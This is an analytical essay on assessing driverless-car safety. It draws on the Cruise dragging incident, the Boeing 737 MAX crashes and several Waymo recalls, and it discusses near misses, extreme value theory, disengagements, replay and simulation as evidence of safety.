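On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which the taxi was programmed to pull out of traffic. It dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

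Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had handled the accident. The firm reported to their boards in January 2024 that Cruise staff had watched the full video overnight and learned of the dragging. About a hundred employees knew by the time Cruise met regulators the next day. Cruise's representatives tried to play the video in those meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to the press.

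| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 October | The taxi drags the pedestrian. |
| 3 October | Cruise staff know of the dragging, but the company does not tell regulators about it plainly. |
| 24 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's driverless permits. |
| 26 October | Cruise stops driverless service throughout the US. |
| 7 November | Cruise recalls 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. |

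In the recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles, so the expected number of repeats in the three and a half weeks before Cruise stopped running them was well below one. The delay was still serious because regulators needed the information to decide whether the cars should keep running.

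Cruise could hardly have tested this repair through live driving. Even at the higher estimated rate, it would have needed to drive 30 million miles without a repeat, six times as far as it had driven by then, just to show that the new software was no worse than the old. The company never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

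Pilots fly the Boeing 737 MAX, but one of its control programs could push the nose down without their approval. On 29 October 2018, that program acted on a false reading from a single sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded quickly. On 7 November it ordered airlines to remind pilots how to counter the nose-down movements, and Boeing began work on a software change. In early December, FAA analysts estimated that the design, if left uncorrected, would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly in time (House transportation committee, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

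On 10 March 2019, 19 weeks after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew had switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but could not move the trim wheel by hand. They later switched the power back on, and the program pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March and did not clear the repaired design until November 2020.

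The forecast of fifteen crashes over the fleet's life was probably much too low. The analysts assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and fly for decades, which works out at roughly one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying by March 2019, so at the estimated rate, the chance of another crash within those 19 weeks was only about 1%. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but more likely the interim instructions to pilots worked less well than the analysts had assumed. The delay formula can underestimate the risk in the same way, because an assessor often has to guess $\lambda$ from a single event.

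### Waymo's errors by their consequences

Most of Waymo's recent faults became known before anyone was hurt. The table lists four faults that led to recalls, with the worst known result of each and how long the repair took. Waymo later found more closed-lane errors and had no repair for them in November 2026.

| Fault | Worst known result | First known event | Repair on every affected car | Time taken |
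|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to detect chains and gates | At least seven low-speed crashes, no injuries reported | 2022 | Late December 2024 | Two years or more |
| Passing stopped school buses | No collision | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | No collision reported | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Moving off after an officer's stop signal | One collision, apparently without injury | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 26 weeks |

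Other incidents have hurt people. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. Four vehicles got past. The driver of a fifth swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Its review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag found that other drivers caused most of them, and that Waymo's own mistakes nearly always came from excessive caution. Stopping is often the safe response, but it was dangerous on a freeway without a shoulder.

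In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the company's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo reported minor injuries and argued that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car should have been driving more cautiously near a school. This may not have been a software error. The car could have braked extremely well and still have approached too fast.

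### School buses

Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them from blocking buses. Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

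The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known event followed on 22 September. That day a Waymo in Atlanta also drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to students getting off. A media report about it led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's investigators had only that one incident on file (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), but they judged it highly likely that there had been others because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

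Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. This was fairly quick for a subtle fault, but at two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the last update.

By late November, the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just walked in front of the car was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*. Waymo's recall filing mentions only 12 citations from all cities. Cameras on the district's buses could record passing cars, so the district was well placed to notice violations the company might miss.

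School Bus Fleet quoted the district's complaint that five violations came after Waymo sent a reassuring letter on 5 November. Those five do not prove that the repair failed, because Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November.

Later events are better evidence. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The software had stopped the car and requested help, so the remaining error was the assistant's, and a repair to the driving software could not have prevented it.

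In November 2026, the regulator opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Most of the violations came after the repair, but that count isn't adjusted for miles driven. Even at two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have driven about 100 million miles in the year after the repair, against 16 million in the eight weeks before it was complete. The rate per mile could have fallen by two-thirds while the number of violations doubled. The repair probably helped, but it did not end the violations. Eight months without a citation would be encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody reports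 it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. At the press event before the launch, its engineers noted that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company therefore knew of the general hazard before its cars carried paying passengers on freeways.

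The first of the six Phoenix errors came five months later, on 11 April 2026, and the other five came on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved the cars' response to closures, and then lifted the restrictions. It restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, the day after the seven Bay Area entries.

Injury counts don't include experiences like Elliot Slade's, which he recounts in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In one of the May incidents, a car carrying Slade and his fiancée sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit, and he thought they were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides.

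Waymo's safety board decided on recall 26E035 on 8 June. The repair improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so remote staff could do more to help those cars. According to NHTSA's amended record, Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

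Eight of the autumn's eleven closed-lane incidents happened by 6 November. The other three happened on 9 November, after Waymo tightened its restrictions. The new recall, 26E086, covers all 4,488 driverless cars, including those with a newer generation of the system that the June recall did not cover. By 20 November, the company had halted freeway service across the US and was still working on a repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

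There were 13 events in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, so the count alone gives little sign that the June repair worked. The rate per mile may have fallen if Waymo's cars drove many more freeway miles in autumn, but Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage for those periods. The events also came in clusters, with five cars on one day and seven on another, so a few weeks without events could simply mean that no car met an arrangement of cones that triggers the error.

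The details of the events also changed. In April the cars missed signs on ramps, in May they drove between cones, and on 6 November one tried to get around a moving police roadblock. The June software improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

California will keep its freeway ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work. In the meantime, the company plans to keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News. Waymo will therefore learn next from trials in which a person can intervene, although road workers will still be nearby.

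### The officer's hand signal

On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This account of recall 26E087 comes from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and The Straits Times gives the same cause more briefly.

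A crash report that Waymo filed that month probably describes the same event. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces it with the day removed. According to the report, the collision happened in Austin while the Waymo was moving at 8 mph, no injuries were reported, and both cars were damaged and had to be towed. The narrative describes the Waymo stopping and then proceeding once the cross traffic had cleared, but does not mention that an officer had told the car to stay where it was. If the two accounts describe one crash, anyone who read only the crash report would have known about the collision but not about the fault.

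Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. At 4 million miles a week, its cars would have driven 104 million miles in those 26 weeks. Even if such a collision happened only once in 100 million miles, the company should have expected about one more before the update was complete.

No public record shows why the work took so long. Waymo and the regulator had been discussing how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control. The right behaviour is hard to specify because a car should keep following an officer's signal after losing sight of him, but it can't wait forever if he has left.

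### Whether early deployment is worth the cost

Most of these errors hurt nobody, and Waymo still learned from them. The best example is the chain and gate fault, which caused at least seven low-speed crashes with no reported injuries before an update fixed all 1,212 affected vehicles, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. When a human driver learns to avoid chains, other drivers do not improve. If harmless errors are much more common than harmful ones, a company that watches its fleet closely can fix many faults before they injure anyone.

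Delaying the release of driverless cars also leads to deaths, because people keep driving while developers improve the cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They made the comparison under many assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the cases over the first decades and in every case over the longer term. The difference could exceed half a million lives.

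The argument is strong when the cars are safer at release. But showing a 10% improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, according to the formula in Kalra's earlier RAND report, so nobody could know from road testing before release that a fleet was safer. A fleet that seemed 10% safer could just as easily be 10% more dangerous, and releasing it early would then cause more deaths until somebody noticed.

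Waymo is now in a much better position than that hypothetical fleet, at least on surface streets. If its reported rates are right, its cars have about six fewer serious-injury crashes in eight weeks than human drivers would have over the same distance. Halting the whole fleet for eight weeks over a fault that has hurt nobody could therefore do more harm than good, if human drivers covered most of those miles instead.

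The same calculation does not justify keeping every part of the service open. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so taking the cars off freeways gives up no demonstrated safety benefit. An average improvement can also hide a new danger to a particular group. For example, fewer crashes elsewhere in the city do not make up for the danger to road workers when a car enters their closed lane.

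Passengers can choose another taxi, but the people in the pickup truck, the child in Santa Monica and the workers behind the cones had no such choice. Nobody consents to drunk or distracted human drivers either, and people may reasonably prefer a stranger who crashes less often. But elected officials can at least set the rules for human drivers, while city officials in California have little power over driverless cars, as state senator Dave Cortese complained to Baron. The same article reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were transparent about safety, a condition that Cruise failed to meet in 2023.

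Quick repairs reduce the risk to bystanders only when they work. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the federal regulator, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had complied. Waymo said its software updates were enough and declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The January violation, in which the remote assistant gave the wrong answer, happened at about 7:55 in the morning. Keeping the cars off Austin's roads during those hours would have prevented it, whatever its cause, and left the rest of the service running.

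## Using near misses and supervised trials as early warnings

Close calls can reveal a fault before anyone is injured. They are also far more common than injuries, so a trial of ordinary length might contain enough of them to be informative. Since April 2026, California has required 50,000 miles with a test driver aboard before a company can run a light vehicle without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). At the human crash rate that IIHS found, drivers would average only 0.2 police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a trial without a crash would prove very little. The same miles could easily contain hundreds of milder events.

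### Time to collision and hard braking

A near miss is an event that came close to harm by a stated measure but caused none. The usual measure is time to collision, the time two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A taxi 12 metres behind a stopped van and approaching it at 8 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a serious conflict. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version for junctions, where vehicles turn across each other. This version divides the shortest distance between the two vehicles' outlines, measured along the direction of their relative motion, by their relative speed.

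Hard braking is easier to record because it requires only the car's own speed. California counts a braking event when a car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hard braking by human drivers identifies dangerous roads. It compares braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's in-car phone software, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Eighteen times as many road segments had hard braking as had a reported crash. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjusting for road type, lanes and ramps. At one spot on US-101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, traffic joining the freeway has to cross traffic leaving it within 100 metres. Drivers there braked hard over 70 times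 as often as on the average California freeway, and had more than 80 crashes in ten years.

On the usual reading of Li and colleagues' model, doubling the hard-braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California, so an assessor can't apply one state's conversion rate to the other. The study compared roads rather than vehicles. A taxi company could use it to choose streets to avoid, but not to decide whether its new release is safer than the last one. The study was also not a forecast, because the braking data come from September 2025, after the crashes.

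Hard braking is more ambiguous in a driverless car. The car may have detected a danger late, responded well to somebody else's mistake, or braked for no reason. In 2023 the federal regulator investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking after several of its cars were hit from behind. It closed the case when Cruise changed the software. Hard braking can therefore cause a crash as well as serve as a warning.

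### Extreme value theory

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses does not by itself give the probability of a crash. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a data set, can be used to estimate that probability. Engineers also use it to estimate floods higher than any on record.

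The assessor divides the driving into equal blocks and takes the shortest time to collision in each. Reversing the sign makes larger values more dangerous and puts contact at zero. The assessor then fits a distribution to these block extremes. It has a location $\mu$, a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, which determines how quickly the extreme end of the distribution thins out. The probability of contact in one block is the part of the distribution at or beyond zero:

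$$P(\text{contact}) = 1-\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\left(\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

Suppose the taxi company drives 100,000 supervised miles without touching anything. Its engineers split them into 100 blocks of 1,000 miles and fit $\mu=-1.5$ seconds, $\sigma=0.25$ and $\xi=0$, so the closest approach in a typical block was about 1.5 seconds. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $1-\exp(-e^{\mu/\sigma})$, which gives a 0.25% chance of contact per block, or about one contact per 400,000 miles.

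If the engineers are sure that the shape is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from one contact per 150,000 miles to one per 1.1 million. The zero-failure rule is much less informative. For the same 100,000 contact-free miles, it excludes only rates above one per 33,000 miles.

But the engineers can't be sure of the shape. With 100 blocks, its margin of error is about 0.14 either way. The table shows what happens if they change the shape slightly and keep the other two values the same.

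| Shape $\xi$ | Chance of contact in 1,000 miles | Average distance per contact |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.01% | 9.5 million miles |
| 0 | 0.25% | 400,000 miles |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 110,000 miles |

The data fit all three rows, and the company has had no contacts that would help it choose between them. Even a scrape counts as a contact, so a claim about injuries needs a further step.

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes how Anis and colleagues applied this method to driverless cars' own recordings to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

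### A comparison with real crashes in Leeds

Liu and colleagues at the University of Leeds checked estimates of this kind against crashes at five junctions with traffic lights. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each junction, using a traffic model trained on recordings of human driving. They then fitted a distribution to all the conflicts beyond a chosen threshold, a common variant of the method that uses only the worst conflict in each block, and compared the predicted crash rates with police records from 2021 to 2023. Because the crashes had already happened, the study did not test whether the estimates could predict later ones.

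Fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results put all five predictions within the 95% confidence intervals around the real crash rates. This test was easy to pass because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years. The intervals were so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five.

The predictions were also sensitive to the fitting method. When the researchers pooled the five simulated hours before fitting, only three predictions fell within the intervals, and the prediction for one junction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, even though the simulated conflicts were the same. The annual figures also come from scaling up the morning peak as if all 8,760 hours of the year were equally busy.

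Still, the averaged predictions correctly identified the junction with the most crashes and came within about a factor of three of the real rates, without using any crash records. That is useful for comparing road layouts before anyone builds them, but far too imprecise to show that one release of driving software is 20% safer than another.

### Whether near misses and crashes share causes

Extrapolating from near misses assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. Li and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers proposed for testing this assumption: near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Most studies check the correlation, because establishing causes requires detailed crash investigations.

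The Leeds simulations give some reason to doubt that realistic near misses are enough. The trained traffic model produced conflicts much like those between human drivers, but its crash rates were unrealistic. At one junction it produced crashes at a rate equivalent to 47,304 a year, when the real figure is fewer than three. At other junctions it produced none. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of crashes in the training data. A model can evidently reproduce near misses well without reproducing what turns them into collisions.

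Driverless cars have a more basic problem, because a fleet usually measures near misses with its own sensors and software. If the software doesn't detect a cyclist, the car doesn't brake for them, and its log contains no time to collision with the cyclist. Errors of judgement can be just as hard to detect with these measures. A Waymo can drive past a stopped school bus or into an empty closed lane without braking hard or coming within two seconds of hitting anything.

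In another invented example, a fleet has eight crashes a year. Four come from late braking, which also causes thousands of near misses, and four come from objects the cars never perceive. A new release halves the late braking but doubles the missed objects. Recorded near misses fall by half, while crashes rise from eight to ten.

A rise in near misses is a good reason to investigate, but a fall is weak evidence of safety unless the assessor knows what kinds of crashes the fleet has. Roadside cameras and drones can supply some of the missing data because they record cyclists even when the car doesn't, but they cover only the places where they are deployed.

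### Disengagements and what replay adds

In a supervised trial, a safety driver sits at the wheel, ready to take over. Disengagements, when control passes from the system to that driver, are common. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) counted every time automated driving ended, for any reason, during Waymo's 2019 trial in the Phoenix area. They estimated that the driver's takeover prevented a contact in 27 cases, less than 0.1% of the total. The cars must therefore have had more than 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles on average.

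A raw count of disengagements mixes trivial events with serious ones. In October 2021, the software in a test car run by Pony.ai, another driverless-car developer, shut itself down because of a rounding error, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The count would give that event the same weight as a takeover by a driver who disliked the ride.

The safety driver's intervention also prevents engineers from seeing what the car would have done next. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo estimates this. Engineers start a simulation from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the takeover, and feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software. They then check whether the simulated car overlaps the recorded position of another road user.

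An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a collision. Suppose the car was slowing for a pedestrian when the safety driver saw that the pedestrian wasn't going to cross and sped up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind it, still following its recorded path, drives through it. A real driver would have braked. In such cases the engineers replace the recorded path with a model of how people react and check for contact again.

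With this method, Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts in the supervised miles and a further 65,000 driverless miles. Counting only the 18 that actually happened would have left out the 29 that were simulated, including five of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag.

The simulated outcomes depend on the reaction model, which produces one fixed response to each situation. Real drivers' reaction times vary enough to affect whether two vehicles collide. In one case, a driver was going the wrong way in the Waymo's lane late at night. The engineers assumed that this driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so the simulation ended with a 29 mph impact against the stopped Waymo. An alert driver might have avoided the collision. Even when the assumptions about people are right, an inaccurate simulator can produce the wrong result.

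Waymo replayed each event with the software the car had been running at the time. Its engineers had used these events to improve later versions, so a good result from a later version might have shown only that it could handle situations its developers had already studied.

Eight airbag-level contacts in about 6.2 million miles is a rate of 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's driverless service has since recorded 0.29 per million miles, with newer software and in more cities. The cars may have improved, or the replay may have been too pessimistic, and the published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

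Engineers also need a takeover to start a replay from. If neither the car nor the safety driver notices a danger, and the car avoids a collision by luck, the engineers have nothing to replay. Uber's car in Tempe had a safety driver, but she did not intervene in time.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, a person or an older software release drives the car while a new release receives the same sensor data and logs when it would have braked or turned. The new release does not control the car, so it adds no risk to the public, and a company can test it on every mile its fleet drives.

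The weakness of shadow running is that the software's decisions never affect what the car does. If the new release would have turned left and the car goes straight on, the sensors no longer record what the release would have encountered. Shadow running is therefore good for comparing decisions moment by moment, such as which release would have braked sooner, but working out their consequences takes a simulator. A disagreement between the two drivers also doesn't show which was right, and if both miss a closed lane, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

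Waymo's engineers run new software on recordings of past drives, partly to look for failures that nobody has thought of, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). The company calls these runs simulated deployments and uses them to estimate how often the cars would have collided with something. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that the estimate depends on correctly understanding how people would have reacted to the car.

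### Why a falling disengagement rate does not prove safety

Disengagements per mile tend to fall as a company gains experience, but Zhao and colleagues reject extrapolating this trend to decide when the cars are safe. The rate depends on the safety driver as well as the car, since nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong and inattentive ones miss real danger. As the software improves, drivers have less to do and trust it more, so they may become slower to intervene when they should. The rate can then fall partly because supervision has got worse. If regulators judge a company by this rate, the company also has a reason to reduce takeovers instead of risk.

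Even an accurate trend doesn't show that the latest release is safe. A rate can fall over several years although some updates made the cars worse, and a forecast based on past releases won't reflect a bad update, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations, until the failures begin.

Zhao and colleagues accept the same trends for planning. In earlier work, they fitted software reliability growth models, which describe how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data, then improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors. A company could use such a forecast to decide how many test cars and safety drivers it will need next year, where a mistake mostly wastes time and money. They also allow that a trend might serve as the prior belief for conservative Bayesian inference. But somebody would first have to remove the spurious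 takeovers from the log, add the dangers that everyone missed, and show that the model is reliable when its confidence is very high.

Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, worked out how a company could schedule its road tests using hazardous events, among which they include disengagements. In their model, the company gains $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, when its tests establish enough confidence in the system, and loses $1-\eta$ for each hazardous event. If $K$ events have occurred in $N$ tests, each further test has an expected cost of $(1-\eta)K/N$. The gain can never exceed $\eta$, so a company looking only one quarter ahead should run at most

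$$n = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\times\frac{N}{K}$$

tests in that quarter. If the gain and the loss have equal weight and there have been four events in 100 tests, the limit is 25. The calculation takes it for granted that the chosen event is a sign of danger. That is tolerable in a schedule, but a safety claim needs evidence for it.

### What an assessor can check

A count can fall because someone has changed its definition. California stopped requiring disengagement reports in April 2026, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old requirement as covering even precautionary and routine interventions, while the State Assembly's paper describes it more narrowly, as covering failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety. Since two parts of the state government describe the measure differently,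 companies may well have counted differently too.

Companies must now report takeovers that follow a "system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes many uninformative takeovers, but it may also exclude some of the best warnings. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading steadily into a closed lane, a company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned. An assessor should ask for those cases separately and not combine the old and new counts into one trend.

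California's definition of hard braking is precise, but it leaves out roads with speed limits below 35 mph and cars running under a deployment permit, such as Waymo's taxis. On a street with a typical school-zone limit, a company would not have to report a test car that braked the way the Waymo in Santa Monica did before hitting a child.

The assessor also needs to know how many events are missing. California's DMV used to learn of driverless cars stranded in traffic from social media and the news, and now requires companies to report these incidents along with their total mileage. For near misses, the assessor can draw a random sample of raw driving video and have independent reviewers look for close calls. If they find 60 and the company had logged every one, then by the zero-failure rule its log is probably missing at most about 5% of the close calls that reviewers can see.

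Testing the link between the milder event and harm takes longer. Before a trial, the company can use its near misses to predict how many contacts its cars will have in the next few million miles, write the prediction down, and later compare it with the actual number. Minor contacts are common enough to make this practical, since Waymo's cars in Phoenix had about three per million miles. The company can also check whether its near-miss counts changed during faults it already knows about. If they stayed steady while its cars were passing school buses or entering closed lanes, a steady count in the new city can't rule out another fault of that kind.

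## Building a simulation and checking it against the road

A company that doesn't want to wait for close calls can create them in a simulation. Its engineers need situations to simulate and a model of the world accurate enough for the results to hold on real streets. Even a realistic simulator can't test how the system handles trams if nobody has added one, and a test with a tram is still no help if the simulated camera images are much clearer than real ones. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and listed both needs among seven that current testing doesn't meet.

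### Hazard lists and varied parameters

The simplest way to find situations to simulate is to have experts list hazards. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) use a hazard analysis to define six scenarios, such as a car ahead that stops suddenly and a child who runs out from between other vehicles. A language model turns each description into code for CARLA, a driving simulator. Engineers then vary five parameters: the car's speed, the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, the angle of approach, the starting distance and the moment the person appears.

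Chandra Shekar and Arab report 100% coverage from a little over 1,000 scenarios, meaning that every value on each of the five scales appeared in at least one test. The scales have 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, which makes 15,120 combinations, so 1,000 tests cover about 7% of them. Nine well-chosen tests would also have scored 100%, because the longest scale has nine values. They also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, which is a stricter measure.

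Even testing all 15,120 combinations would cover only the values on the list. The highest car speed is 50 km/h (about 31 mph), but our taxi company wants to drive on streets with limits up to 45 mph. The approach angles run from 30 to 100 degrees. If the angles are measured from the car's direction of travel, they leave out a person jogging along the road in the same direction as traffic, which is how one pedestrian died in Chandler, Arizona.

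A simulation built from a list of things the car might encounter can still reveal failures its engineers didn't expect. The car may fail at a particular combination of speed, distance and timing for a reason nobody predicted, and search algorithms can test more of these combinations than engineers could by hand. But the simulation can only reveal unexpected responses by the car, because the world around it contains only the things its engineers listed.

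A language model can add scenarios to the list. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the model receives the robot's requirements and a description of its surroundings, then proposes layouts. It may propose some that none of the engineers would have thought of, since its training text covers far more than their documents. A second model checks whether each layout is realistic before the simulation runs. This saves time that would be spent simulating unrealistic layouts, but it could also exclude a strange situation that really happens.

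### Recorded drives

Recordings of real driving can contain situations that nobody imagined. Waymo built its library of over 13,000 collision-avoidance scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix mainly from driving data and a systematic search for relevant types of scenario. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, 48% of the scenarios involve a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist, and the rest involve another vehicle.

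Before the cars drove without safety drivers, Waymo's engineers also checked the library against its supervised trials. They reviewed the collisions that replay predicted would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over, to confirm that the library covered the same challenges. This is a good check because the events came from outside the library, but it can only reveal gaps that the trial fleet happened to encounter.

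As in Waymo's replays of takeovers, recorded road users can't react to the car under test, and simulated ones can behave only in ways their models can produce. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat a point from earlier research that as a car becomes safer, it records fewer dangerous situations, so its developers have less data on the situations that matter most. Human drivers still have plenty of crashes, which is one reason to use data from their crashes.

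### The fatal crashes in Chandler

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) looked at every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a city that overlaps the area where Waymo was running driverless taxis. Of the 107 crashes, the Waymo researchers obtained usable records for 92. They simulated 72 after excluding cases such as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph.

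An outside engineering firm worked out how the vehicles had moved, using police reports, photographs and any other evidence available. The firm did not know that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for. Waymo then replaced one human driver at a time with its own software. In the study, the initiator was the driver who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and a responder was a driver who had to react to it.

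A Waymo that keeps to the speed limit reaches a junction later than a speeding driver did, so it might miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the Waymo's starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They started it far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range. The simulated other driver never braked or swerved. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

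| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The Waymo avoided 32 crashes as responder, and in 20 of them it did not need to brake hard or steer sharply. In all four crashes that became less severe, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path. In the most improved of the four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of a serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In the least improved, the speed fell from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

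The 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the initiators made mistakes like running red lights, drifting out of their lanes or turning without enough of a gap. Software that follows the rules of the road avoids these mistakes almost by design. The crashes also include only mistakes that humans made. Waymo's software can make different kinds of mistakes, as its school-bus violations showed, but Scanlon and colleagues did not simulate crashes that it might cause itself.

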